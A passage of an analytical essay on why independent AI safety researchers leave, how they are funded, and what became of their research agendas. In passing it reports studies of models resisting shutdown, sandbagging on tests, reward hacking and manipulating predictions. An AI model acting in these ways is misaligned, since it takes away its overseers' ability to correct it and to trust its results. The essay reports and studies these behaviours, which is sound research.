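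A high retention rate is compatible with very insecure careers, as one participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out. One MATS alumnus had been applying for years for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances, and wrote that working on short grants had been "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". The participant also concluded that most people who stay in AI safety are moving between temporary positions. That is too strong, because nobody has published the share with permanent jobs, and only a minority of the 647 had done more than one fellowship.

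### Why researchers join frontier labs

Pay is one attraction of a frontier lab. Under the LTFF's 70% rule, someone who could get a lab job would usually have to accept less money and less security to stay independent. A doctoral student who had been through MATS gave several reasons for joining Anthropic. They wanted to contribute directly to safety research that could influence policy at Anthropic and elsewhere, learn how to do research and engineering on the largest models, and build up savings and a record that would help their career.

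The chance to work with colleagues also attracts independent researchers to labs. One independent researcher, who had given up income and career prospects to work on alignment, thought they would be far more effective in a group. They wanted someone to share the routine programming for their experiments and a reviewer to point out mistakes. A lab can provide both, but so can a nonprofit or a good university group.

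Labs also have computing power and access to models that outsiders may not be able to study. Some MATS fellows worried about paying for computing while they depended on grants. These resources matter most to empirical researchers. Someone who develops a mathematical theory of agency gains much less from extra computing power, and may give up the freedom to choose their own questions by joining a lab.

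A shortage of grants may also push people towards labs. In 2023, one of the LTFF's managers guessed that more researchers were going to Anthropic because the fund lacked money. The manager knew of people applying to teams there that improve AI capabilities because they could find no other reasonably secure work with at least some connection to safety. The manager suspected that a good fraction of the people the fund wanted to support but couldn't afford would have been much less likely to join a lab if they had received a grant.

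This is plausible, and the manager had spoken to many of the people concerned. The manager had also chosen a job at ARC Evals, a safety nonprofit, over an offer from Anthropic, which suggests that a good nonprofit job can keep people out of labs too. But the manager's claim was a guess based on conversations, and nobody has compared people who narrowly received a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

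The labs also hire few people, which limits the effect. Suppose a shortage leaves 100 researchers without grants, so 30 of them apply to labs, and the labs accept one in ten. Three people join labs who otherwise wouldn't have, and the other 97 have to do something else. These numbers are invented, but they show how the manager could be right even if most people who lose their funding never work at a lab. Moehn, for instance, went back to software after two funds rejected him.

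Grants can also lead people into labs later. Another LTFF manager agreed with the guess as long as money was scarce, because the fund could then support only the strongest applicants. With more money, this manager would also have paid talented people to learn, and expected those grants to carry a greater risk of advancing AI capabilities. Someone who spends six months learning to train models becomes easier for a lab to hire. More grants could therefore keep established researchers independent while helping some newcomers get lab jobs.

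Only one of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey said they were working on AI capabilities, and MATS identified two others who answered later. Alumni who had joined capabilities teams may have been less willing to reply to a programme meant to make AI safer. The low number is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how many MATS alumni have worked at labs in any role, because those on safety teams generally described their work as alignment.

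### Universities, nonprofits and new organisations

For someone who can't get or doesn't want a lab job, a PhD is a safer career choice than independent research. A researcher at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, argued that someone with a mediocre PhD still has the title, whereas a couple of years of independent research without good papers or software looks weak on a CV. This gives people a reason to leave independent work early, before a long gap in their record puts off other employers.

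It isn't always clear whether someone who moves to a university is still an alignment researcher. One MATS alumnus went back to a PhD at Imperial College London and tried to turn an idea from the programme into a PhD project. Another became a postdoc on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. A survey that records only employers would put both in the same category.

Nonprofits and government institutes have hired many former fellows. MATS lists Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute alongside the large AI companies as employers of more than 200 of its alumni, but doesn't say how many work at each. Bailey's move to the UK government's AI task force suggests that such organizations suit some independents partly because a team can use a good engineer who would rather leave the research questions to others.

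These organisations can't hire everyone who wants to leave independent work, because they have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. The FAR AI researcher doubted that working alone would produce many more supervisors, because people learn to lead research by working with others who already do it well. But another participant in the discussion guessed that the best junior researchers could lead teams after a year or two of alignment research on their own.

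Some start organisations. About 10% of MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. The figure excludes start-ups that had already closed, so it doesn't measure how risky this route is. Founders have colleagues, but they still face some of the problems of independent research, and they have to raise money for their colleagues' salaries as well as their own. Several fellows in the 2024 extension who considered founding an organisation worried about finding continuous funding and competing with groups that had more resources.

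### Who writes about leaving

Most people who stop doing independent research probably take a job, stop posting and gradually lose touch without ever publishing an explanation. Those who do publish one may be more likely to enjoy writing, still care what the community thinks or have an argument they want others to consider. Moehn wanted people to learn from his mistakes, and the author who wrote about suffering wanted to start a discussion, but someone who left because they needed to pay rent has less reason to write about it.

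Published accounts can give a very misleading impression of why researchers leave. Suppose that 80 researchers leave for ordinary jobs and two of them write about it, while 20 leave over a disagreement and six of them write about it. Three quarters of the published accounts would then concern disagreements, even though disagreements caused only a fifth of the exits.

People who do explain themselves may also leave things out. They may need references from former colleagues or hope for another grant, which makes it risky to criticise a mentor or funder. Others may blame a lack of money because that is less painful than saying their research wasn't good enough. Moehn gave both reasons, which makes his account more credible, but even he changed his mind about his main mistake within nine months.

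Surveys and online profiles don't remove the bias. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The analysis includes four people from the 2024 extension and lists all four as working at both an AI safety organisation and a frontier lab. That can't be true of all four unless it counts labs as safety organisations, so its figures are a poor guide to who employs former fellows. Less than a year earlier, 3 of the 18 people from the same extension who replied had no job.

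The LinkedIn data have a similar gap, covering only 218 of the about 446 fellows MATS had trained. One reader suggested that some of the others had left AI safety and no longer mentioned a programme their new employers wouldn't recognise. Others might have removed it once they were senior enough, perhaps to avoid messages from strangers. Leaving out the first group would make retention look too high, while leaving out the second would make it look too low. The reader thought the first group was probably larger.

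Grantmakers and training programmes could collect better data because they have the names of everyone they paid, including people who left without explanation. They could contact all of them one, three and five years later, ask what they were doing and how long their current funding or contract would last, and publish the number who didn't reply.

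## What happened to particular agendas after a researcher left

In this section, an agenda has ended if nobody continues it after an independent researcher stops, moved if it continues in another place or with other people, and changed if it keeps its name but its research questions are different. The table lists the same details for five agendas that began with, or included, independent researchers.

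| Agenda and exit | Central question | Others who worked on it | Public output afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification: Moehn left the field in March 2020 | How can people supervise an AI more capable than themselves? | Christiano, Ought and others | None from Moehn's project | Project ended, agenda moved |
| Mechanistic interpretability: Nanda was at Google DeepMind by 2025 | What computations take place inside an AI model? | 100 to 200 full-time equivalents in 2025 | Experiments and a new research plan | Changed |
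| Sparse autoencoders: Cunningham and Riggs, exit dates unclear | Which concepts make up a model's internal state? | 50 to 100 full-time equivalents in 2025 | 44 papers and posts in one year's list | Moved |
| Shard theory: Turner was at Google DeepMind by 2025 | How does training give a system its values? | Quintin Pope and others | Experiments on training and steering models | Changed |
| QACI: Leake founded Orthogonal in spring 2023 | Can anyone write down a goal that is safe for a very capable AI to pursue? | Julia Persson | A mathematical version of the goal | Moved, then unknown |

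Much of the evidence comes from two annual surveys of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Their compilers used public information and spent only an hour or two on each entry, so the surveys are better evidence that work exists than that it has stopped.

### Moehn's experiments on mistaken overseers

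Christiano's agenda, iterated amplification, is meant to address the problem that people struggle to check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Together they should do better than either would alone. Researchers then train a new model to give the combined answers directly, which they call distillation, and the person uses it to tackle harder questions. If this works, the model keeps improving while everything it learns can still be traced back to human judgement.

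Moehn wanted to know what happens when the person, whom researchers call the overseer, makes mistakes. Suppose that an answer depends on 100 small judgements, each with a 1% chance of error, and that any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

One remedy is to make each judgement three times and take the majority verdict. If the mistakes are independent, this cuts the error rate for each judgement from 1% to about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³), and the whole answer is right about 97% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain could be much smaller. The extra votes may also be unnecessary, since a model that learns from mostly correct answers could pick up the right rule and ignore the occasional error. Moehn hoped to find out whether iterated amplification needs a remedy like this in practice.

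According to *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he chose the question from 23 possible projects he had written up and worked on it between June 2019 and February 2020. He planned to take the program that Christiano and colleagues had used in an earlier study, add mistakes by the overseer and measure how often the final answers were wrong. He would then switch the program from supervised learning, in which a model copies example answers, to reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, and repeat the measurements. He got as far as some first experiments with a very small model on easy tasks and an analysis of how to make the switch. In July 2021 he added a note to his public files saying they showed the research as it stood when he left.

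Moehn's project ended, but Christiano's agenda had never depended on him. Ought, which had turned Moehn down for a job, was working on similar ideas and later became Elicit. The 2024 survey describes one of Elicit's safety aims as supervising how an AI reaches an answer rather than the outcome. In 2025 Google DeepMind had a team for "amplified oversight", while Arb Research lists Christiano under a different problem, extracting information that a model holds but doesn't output. Other groups have therefore taken up the general question, though not necessarily with Christiano's original method.

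The field lost an answer to Moehn's narrower question. His written plan would make it easier for someone else to resume the work, but that person would also have the other 22 project ideas to choose from.

### Nanda and the change in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm a neural network has learned. Researchers look for the parts of the network involved in a task, form a theory of what each part does, and change its activity to see whether the output changes as expected. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models use trigonometry to add numbers. If a model represents numbers as angles, it can add two of them by combining rotations. Safety researchers hope that understanding the algorithm will let them predict what a model will do in untested situations.

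In November 2022, Hobbhahn used Nanda as an example of a researcher with his own agenda. By 2025 Nanda had moved to Google DeepMind and was still working on interpretability, but his main question had changed. He and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists him under "pragmatic interpretability". People who take this approach start with a specific safety problem and use whatever simple tools help, rather than trying to reverse-engineer the whole model.

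His work with Senthooran Rajamanoharan on shutdown resistance illustrates the difference. Some models had interfered with attempts to turn them off, and the two asked whether a drive for self-preservation or merely ambiguous instructions caused this. They could investigate that without a complete account of how the models work.

A critic of labs might say that Google DeepMind pulled Nanda away from a deeper question towards one more useful to the company. Another explanation is that the original approach produced disappointing results, some of which his team published. An independent researcher might have changed direction for the same reason, although probably later if they had less computing power to run the tests.

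Other researchers also continued full reverse-engineering without Nanda. Arb Research lists 33 outputs on it in 2025 and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on it. So the verdict "changed" describes Nanda's own programme better than the whole field.

### Sparse autoencoders after their early researchers

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate them. It takes a list of numbers *x* describing the model's internal state and converts it into a much longer list *f*, in which almost every entry is zero. It then uses *f* to produce a reconstruction *x̂* of the original. Training minimises

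‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Ideally, each entry of *f* comes to stand for one concept that a person can recognise. If an entry stood for deception, a developer could watch for it.

Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and colleagues were among the first to apply this method to language models, in 2023. Two years later, it was one of the busiest topics in AI safety. Arb Research lists 44 outputs and gives the funders as "everyone, roughly", including frontier labs, the LTFF and Coefficient Giving. Neither Cunningham nor Riggs is among the nine people it names for the topic, so the agenda no longer depended on them, regardless of when they stopped working independently.

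One newcomer was Bussmann, whose two-month trial of independent research ended with a failed grant application in 2023. He later wrote about sparse autoencoders with Patrick Leask and Nanda. Their "BatchTopK" autoencoder keeps only the largest entries of *f* across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more concepts than a simple one.

Bussmann was also the lead author of a paper on "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which contain several dictionaries of concepts, each nested inside a larger one. Even the smallest dictionary must reconstruct the input reasonably well by itself. This encourages the autoencoder to keep broad concepts such as "animal" when it also has room for specific breeds of dog. Bussmann's failed application therefore didn't keep him out of research for good, though his later papers don't show how he supported himself in the meantime.

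Joseph Bloom, whom Bailey had helped with engineering, also continued to work on closely related research. By 2025 he was leading published work at the UK's AI Security Institute on using models' internal states to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The agenda's biggest setback came from its results. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks and that it was giving them lower priority. Other researchers found that the method could produce apparently interpretable concepts from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. It could also produce different concepts when trained twice on the same data. These findings suggest that some of the concepts come from the method rather than the model.

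Interest in the method may fall a lot as a result, but that would be a much healthier end for an agenda than losing its only researcher, because people have tested the method, published its failures and can now decide what is worth keeping.

### Turner and shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory as an account of how learning produces values. Suppose a child gets a reward after reaching for a glass of juice. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led the child to reach for it in that situation. After many such experiences, the child has a set of influences on their decisions, or "shards", each active in certain circumstances. The juice shard steers the child toward juice, and not necessarily toward the reward signal that created the shard.

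If AI systems form values in a similar way, a system trained on rewards may have a mixture of values that depends on what it was doing when it was rewarded, and it won't necessarily try to get as much reward as possible. Developers would then need to find training methods that give the shards favourable to humans more influence over the system's decisions.

By 2024 the survey listed "descendants" of shard theory and described them as "more of an empirical ML agenda". Turner, who had lived partly on LTFF grants, was at Google DeepMind by the following year. He had worked there on steering Gemini, the company's language model, by changing its internal activity while it ran. He had also written about self-fulfilling misalignment, the possibility that models learn to behave badly from text predicting that AI will do so.

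Arb Research also names him among the people working on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask the model during training for a mild form of bad behaviour that it might otherwise learn. Because the model is following instructions, it is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. In a related study, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues changed the context of training examples in this way and reduced the model's tendency to exploit loopholes in its task.

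This research relies on an idea very similar to the original theory's, that what a system learns from a reward depends on the circumstances in which it receives it, but it doesn't directly test whether minds consist of shards. It is therefore fairer to say that the agenda changed than that it ended. A researcher who wanted to continue the original theory would find some useful experiments in the later work, but would still have to decide what they imply about it.

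The timing makes it hard to say what effect the move had. An independent researcher could have run many of these experiments on smaller models, and the agenda might have become empirical anyway. However, access to Gemini made one kind of experiment possible.

### Leake's QACI

Tamsin Leake was living on an LTFF grant when she founded Orthogonal, a nonprofit based in Europe, in the spring of 2023. Its main agenda was QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). Of the five agendas in the table, it is the furthest from experiments on existing models.

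The aim is to define a goal in mathematics that would remain safe however capable the AI pursuing it became. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value, so QACI defines the goal through a person who gets time to think about it. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher receives a computer file containing a question, thinks for a fixed interval such as a week, and saves an answer in a second file.
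2. The mathematical goal refers to what the second file *would have contained* if the first had held a different question, for instance about what the AI should value.
3. The answer can be a better description of the goal, or a question for another interval, so the imaginary researcher can spend much longer than a week on the problem.
4. The AI chooses the action that does best by the final answer.

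The 2024 survey compares this to HCH, Christiano's idealised picture of a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult more copies. Moehn had written a program based on the same idea.

A major difficulty is specifying, in mathematics alone, which pattern of data in the universe is the question file and which is the answer. Leake's index of the research, *the QACI alignment plan*, calls this the "blob location problem". A definition that picked out the wrong pattern would give the AI the wrong goal. Leake also thinks that the starting assumptions an AI uses to weigh hypotheses about the world could be a serious danger.

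QACI is particularly hard to test by trial and error. Leake describes a "one-shot" AI that takes a single action, probably designing a more robust successor, without first getting feedback from the world. She argues that a sufficiently intelligent and well-aligned AI would foresee possible failures and avoid them. Neither she nor a skeptic has many experiments to offer as evidence.

At first, founding an organisation strengthened the agenda. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) set out the plan on 5 May, and Leake and Julia Persson later published a mathematical version of the goal. In *Orthogonal*, Leake said that several promising researchers intended to work full time. She expected significant progress within months or years, and hoped to hire people and run a fellowship if she could raise the money.

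But other researchers showed little interest. One person wrote in reply to *Orthogonal* that it was sad to see so few comments on the announcement or the agenda in general. The lack of interest mattered because QACI needed people who could check its mathematics and perhaps take over the agenda. Persson could help with both, but if Orthogonal ran out of money, she would probably have to look for other work at the same time as Leake.

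The 2024 survey still listed QACI among agendas with public output, which suggests that it survived for at least a year after Leake founded Orthogonal. It is unclear whether anyone is still working on it in 2026, and there appears to be no public announcement that it has ended. Its lower visibility is not enough to count it as a failure, but the lack of news is also consistent with work having quietly stopped.

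### Agendas that disappear quietly

QACI's uncertain status is part of a wider problem. According to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the first survey in the series, the field had no shared knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed, or why. The 2024 edition has a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive and a separate list of those that published nothing that year.

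These lists help, but they miss some abandoned agendas. The 2024 survey leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto, so if a researcher spends a year on an idea and then takes a job without ever writing a clear summary, the survey has no entry to move to the graveyard. Even QACI, one of the agendas in the table, had an organisation, a website and a published plan, so the sample is still biased towards work that other people could find.

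Surveys can also miss active agendas. The 2024 edition originally omitted Steven Byrnes's research, which the previous edition had included. He pointed this out in a comment on the survey and linked to his plans for 2025, and the compilers restored the entry. A researcher who had left the field might not have noticed the omission or bothered to correct it.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth illustrates his theory about which agendas disappear with two imagined newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice chooses a hard problem, works on it for a few months and correctly realises that she is making no progress. She moves to policy work, burns out, or loses her funding because she has no results. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. In Wentworth's account, after many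 rounds of this, most of the field is working on problems like Bob's, whether or not they matter most.

Wentworth gives another example, Carol, who stays on a hard problem in name only. When she first sees how difficult it is, she has no idea where to begin and almost immediately switches to an easier version. She later justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that the easier work will help with near-term AI. Alice's agenda ends and Carol's changes, but Wentworth thinks that in both cases one fewer researcher is working on the hard problem.

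The histories here fit Wentworth's theory up to a point. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers plenty to publish and attracted dozens of them, while QACI had few visible contributors. Shard theory survived partly by becoming more empirical. But the pattern would look much the same if researchers had chosen the more promising ideas. Wentworth admits that easy problems could be the right ones to work on, but in the essay he assumes that they mostly aren't.

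His disagreement with Nanda's pragmatic approach is about how much researchers can learn from today's models about much more capable ones. If they can learn a lot, concrete experiments are the best way to discover that an agenda is wrong, as happened with some uses of sparse autoencoders. But if they can learn very little, a researcher could succeed at a long series of experiments without getting any closer to controlling a superintelligent system.

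Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and giving them a community of their own. He says he has tried training people to work on the hardest problems and concluded that nothing substitutes for years of technical study. If he is right, a founder can't protect a conceptual agenda by training any willing newcomer for a few months.

### Agendas that stayed with their founders

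Wentworth's own agenda, natural abstractions, is an example of what can happen without a clear exit. It begins with the observation that people can ignore nearly all the detail in the world and still make good predictions. For example, if you know the bias of a coin, the early flips in a long series don't help you predict the later ones. You can also estimate the bias from either half of the series alone.

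Wentworth looks for other quantities with both properties. In symbols, if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two parts of a system and Λ is the summary, then

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ)

and it must also be possible to recover Λ, at least approximately, from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone. Any two minds that study the system have a reason to notice such a summary, even if they see different parts. If human concepts are often summaries of this kind, AI systems may well develop similar ones. Researchers could then look for a concept such as deception inside a model and intervene when the model uses it.

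The 2024 survey names David Lorrell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat alongside Wentworth. Duleba joined Wentworth in 2026. The agenda has therefore lasted for years and has more people than when he worked alone. It might still suffer badly if he left, because Duleba is currently working full-time to understand the existing theory.

Byrnes took a job without giving up his agenda. He studies "brain-like" AI, which would learn in roughly the way human brains do. He thinks much of the brain, including the cortex, learns about the world from scratch, while other parts provide built-in drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people. Programmers of such an AI would have to write its drives themselves as a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. Byrnes wants to know which reward function would produce an AI that cares about people. Human social instincts are his main example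 of one that at least sometimes works.

Steven Byrnes kept working on much the same central question after he moved from independent research to a research fellowship at Astera. In 2025 he published *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* and a critique of another proposal for AI that learns from experience. He has also substantially revised his introductory series. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* still presents the design of the reward function as a central unsolved problem.

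The introductory series should also make the agenda easier for someone else to take over. Byrnes wrote it to bring people from outside the field up to the open problems, and a successor would need that material first. It doesn't guarantee a successor, and Byrnes appears to be the only person so closely associated with this approach.

Altair had no research partners in 2022 but later found some. By 2024 he was calling his work Dovetail Research, and he named four other people in the 2024 survey: Alfred Harwood, Daniel C, Dalcy K and José Pedro Faustino. He estimated that the group averaged two full-time equivalents over the year.

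Dovetail studies, among other things, the "agent structure problem". The problem is whether a system that reliably steers the world towards some outcome from many different starting points must contain something like a goal, a model of the world and a way of planning, or whether it could do the same thing with a huge list of fixed responses. With an answer, researchers would know when they can infer an AI's internal workings from its behaviour. The problem follows from Altair's earlier question, since a definition of optimization describes the behaviour and the agent structure problem concerns what a system must contain to produce it.

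The 2024 survey described the group's output that year as mostly exposition. To avoid claiming too much, Altair asked the compilers to remove one of the problems they thought the work might help solve. He explained that he aimed to make the problems clearer so that other agendas could solve or avoid them. He therefore still has much the same difficulty judging progress as he had in 2022, but he now has colleagues who can tell him whether a proof is wrong.

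### Do labs preserve independent work?

In 2023, *Consider giving money to people not projects* started an argument about whether donors should support individuals or organisations. When someone suggested that most people do worse alignment research alone, one commenter replied that lab jobs seemed to have caused many alignment researchers to switch to what was basically capabilities work (making AI models more powerful). The commenter thought academics often did the same, or began chasing prestige in ways that destroyed most of the value of their research.

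Another participant described a promising researcher who had joined a lab and was writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research mattered. The participant preferred this to capabilities work, but regretted that the researcher had stopped doing the research that had seemed promising.

The careers of Nanda and Turner don't support the claim about capabilities, since both were publishing safety research at Google DeepMind in 2025. But surveys of safety research can't show how many people have left it, because those people no longer appear in them. The low number of MATS alumni who reported doing capabilities work is better evidence against the claim, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. The risk is still real. Arb Research estimates that fewer than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies work on safety teams, so somebody who changes teams at one of them will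 usually find more jobs outside safety than in it.

The dispute also depends on what counts as capabilities work. A method that steers Gemini towards truthful answers makes it safer in some respects and also a better product. Someone who believes that current models will lead directly to dangerous ones may see work on such a method as a contribution to safety. Someone like Wentworth, who thinks the central problems lie elsewhere, may conclude that a researcher who joins a lab to do this work has left alignment research for engineering.

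The claim about persuasion is harder to judge because it concerns one unnamed person. Nanda also tries to convince people which research matters in his writing on pragmatic interpretability, but he published it openly and continued to run experiments. Independent researchers make such arguments too, as Wentworth did when he criticised most of the field. The lab researcher's document may have done more good than another experiment if it changed what a large team worked on, but outsiders don't know what it contained or whether anyone acted on it.

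Evan Hubinger's move is a better test of whether theoretical work continues at a lab, because he published his intentions beforehand. He had been a research fellow at MIRI for three years, not an independent researcher, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic as a safety researcher. He wrote that he had nothing against MIRI, would keep an affiliation there, and hadn't changed his beliefs about AI safety much. He said language models were becoming "quite scary" and he wanted to be closer to them.

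Hubinger said he would continue doing theoretical research and divide his time between theory and experiments. He expected to spend much of that time on Conditioning Predictive Models, an agenda he had been developing for about six months. The agenda is about how to safely get useful predictions from a language model, understood as a system that predicts text. One danger is that a model asked for an excellent piece of future research will predict what a powerful and hostile AI would write.

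He also warned that he might drop the agenda for something completely different, as he had after writing up a previous one. By 2025 he was leading Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had published an experiment with Nathan Hu showing that a model trained on documents *about* reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to get a high score, does it more. This work is empirical, but it relates to his earlier theory because both concern how a model's behaviour depends on the text it has learned to predict.

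Hubinger's case is evidence against the claim that labs turn safety researchers into capabilities researchers, and some evidence that labs draw theorists towards experiments. But he chose that direction himself and said so before he arrived. People who want to study current models are also more likely to join a lab. Wentworth, Byrnes and Altair have stayed closer to theory outside the labs, but they might have done so anywhere.

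The best argument for organisations in the 2023 discussion was that they can replace people. One participant wrote that if a researcher quits or gets hit by a car, the organisation can hire someone else and the project will continue. The participant suggested that donors ask whether one person can do the work and whether anybody else could take their place. By that standard, an organisation would have suited Moehn's experiment, because another programmer could have followed his plan. It would have helped QACI less unless Orthogonal could find someone who understood the mathematics and believed in the approach.

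Other participants worried that organisations narrow people's aims. One thought organisations were particularly bad for unusual ideas, because researchers need the freedom to follow such ideas wherever they lead. A lab might well have replaced Moehn, but it could also have cancelled his project after the first disappointing experiments.

Labs can also drop an agenda along with the team responsible for it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. A commenter on the 2024 survey objected that it treated the team as if it still existed under another name. The commenter cited press reports that OpenAI had dissolved the team and that its leaders, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. One of the survey's compilers thought that other OpenAI staff were doing related work and that the agenda was being pursued elsewhere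 in the field.

According to Arb Research, OpenAI had no named successor to its Superalignment team by the end of 2025. By then, Leike was leading a team on scalable alignment at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had people working on automated alignment research. The agenda continued after the team that made it famous had ended because people at other organisations wanted to pursue it.

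## How often an exit ends an agenda

None of the yearly "Shallow review" surveys of alignment research gives a rate at which agendas end after a researcher leaves. The surveys try to list every active agenda, but they don't record who has stopped working on one. Somebody could still use them to estimate a rate, after settling several questions about what to count.

### What a count needs

Estimating how often an exit ends an agenda requires a list of agendas made before the exits. Someone who makes the list afterwards will tend to remember the agendas that survived, because people still write about them, and a few whose loss drew attention, but miss the ones that nearly everyone has forgotten.

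The count also needs a rule for who is a contributor. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* names five people under "boundaries", an attempt to define mathematically what separates an agent from its environment, but estimates their combined effort at half a full-time researcher. If everyone named counts as a contributor, four remain when one leaves. If only people who spend at least half their time on the agenda count, there is at most one, and that person's exit could end it.

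Every agenda needs the same follow-up period. Six months without a publication may only mean that a paper is under review, so two years seems a reasonable minimum. Over a much longer period, someone may reach the same question without having heard of the earlier work.

An agenda can continue under another name, so a count of ended agendas needs a way to check for this. One way is to write down each agenda's central question and main method at the start. Two people could then read later work separately and judge whether it still addresses that question, without relying on its title. If they can't tell, the outcome would be recorded as unknown.

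### Four agendas in three surveys

The 2023 survey is a fairly good starting list. Gavin, whose organisation Arb Research now produces the series, included anything he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, so the survey includes small agendas that a list of important papers would have missed. He also estimated staffing in full-time equivalents, though he warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

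Four entries in the main 2023 list have an estimate of one full-time equivalent, including one that Gavin marked "1??". The table shows their status in the next two editions.

| Entry in 2023 | People named in 2023 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-instinct AGI | Byrnes | Own entry, 1 full-time equivalent | Own entry, "Brainlike-AGI Safety" |
| Boundaries | Chris Lakin, Andrew Critch, David Dalrymple | Own entry, 0.5 full-time equivalents | No separate entry |
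| Performative prediction | Rubi Hudson | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Provably safe systems | Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark | Part of a larger entry, 10 to 50 full-time equivalents | Part of "Guaranteed-Safe AI" |

Byrnes's agenda continued to address the same question under a new label. Under the provably safe systems agenda, an AI would have to prove that its proposed actions stay within set limits, so that a separate program could check the proof before letting the AI act. In 2023 Gavin hoped this agenda would merge with a similar one, Open Agency Architecture. The next edition covers both in one entry, which names Omohundro, Tegmark and Dalrymple.

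The other two outcomes are unclear. Hudson's agenda concerns predictions that influence what they predict. An AI rewarded for accuracy might manipulate events to make its predictions come true, and Hudson wanted to remove that incentive by scoring several predictors together. Neither later edition has an entry for this agenda, but he may have continued without the compilers noticing, finished the work or moved on. Boundaries still had some activity in 2024 and then lost its separate entry.

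Two of the four agendas visibly continued, and the outcome of the other two is unknown. These counts don't show how often an exit ends an agenda, because the surveys don't record whether Lakin, Hudson, Omohundro or Tegmark stopped working on anything. Byrnes already had funding from Astera in 2023, so his move to a fellowship there can't count as an exit after the list began.

Slightly larger agendas did a little better. Six entries in the 2023 list have an estimate of two full-time equivalents, some with a question mark. Four of them still had their own entries in 2025, including Kosoy's mathematical agenda and Wentworth's natural abstractions. One of the other two was a project on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's capabilities might suddenly outgrow the methods keeping it safe. Gavin described its three researchers as having worked on it in the past, and its 2023 output was a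 postmortem, so it had probably ended already. Two of the four smaller agendas kept their entries, and if one more had done so, the smaller agendas would have the higher rate.

### Why later editions can mislead

An agenda can disappear from the surveys because the compilers changed their categories. For 2025, Arb Research reorganised the list to be "less charisma-based and more about solution type". This makes sense for readers looking for approaches to a problem, but it is particularly likely to remove the separate entries for agendas that people associate with one researcher, which are the most important ones to track when counting exits.

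The compilers have also searched harder each year. The survey had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Some of the increase came from growth in the field, but an agenda that first appears in 2025 could have been active for years. Arb Research warns that the absence of a paper or researcher from the survey isn't strong evidence against their relevance.

The 2025 edition contains some errors of a different kind. Its compilers used language models to help sort thousands of links, then reviewed the results. A member of one of the teams covered in the survey commented that three of the team's outputs had correct links but apparently invented titles. One listed critique didn't seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder. The commenter didn't know how many other sections had the same problem, so anyone using the list as data would have to open and check the links.

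Active researchers can correct such mistakes, as with Byrnes's missing entry in 2024, but people who have left are less likely to. Something similar seems to have happened a year earlier, when *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 survey, linked his name to research on training AI with brain data. A commenter who was almost certainly Byrnes replied that he had never done such research and linked to a summary of his actual project. The compiler said he would probably add a section on it to the main list.

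Counting agendas from a survey's list could make exits look more damaging than they are. Suppose the compilers overlook two active agendas. The first still has its founder, who complains and gets it restored. The founder of the second has left, and the new contributor doesn't follow the surveys, so it stays off the list. The count would wrongly record the second agenda as having ended after its founder left.

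A better method would be to start from the fixed 2023 list and trace each agenda separately, by searching for recent work and asking the people named. Later editions would help with the search but wouldn't determine whether an agenda had ended.

### Agendas that only seem to have died

Most of the 17 entries in the surveys' 2023 "graveyard" have not clearly ended. By a rough count, 11 have a note pointing to a possible successor, a new name or similar work elsewhere. For example, *Appendices to the live agendas* records that impact measures, which try to limit an AI's side effects, had turned into work on "power aversion". Counting all 17 as endings would give nearly three times as many endings as counting only the six without such a note.

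Even those six may be an overcount. One is the automation of semantic interpretability, which uses software to propose explanations of what parts of a neural network do. The 2024 survey lists new work on automatic descriptions of neurons, which seems to have much the same aim.

Debate is a clearer example. AI systems argue for opposing answers so that a human judge can spot mistakes they couldn't have found alone. Debate was listed in the graveyard in 2023 because people had started calling it something else. By 2025 it was listed under its own name again, with six outputs.

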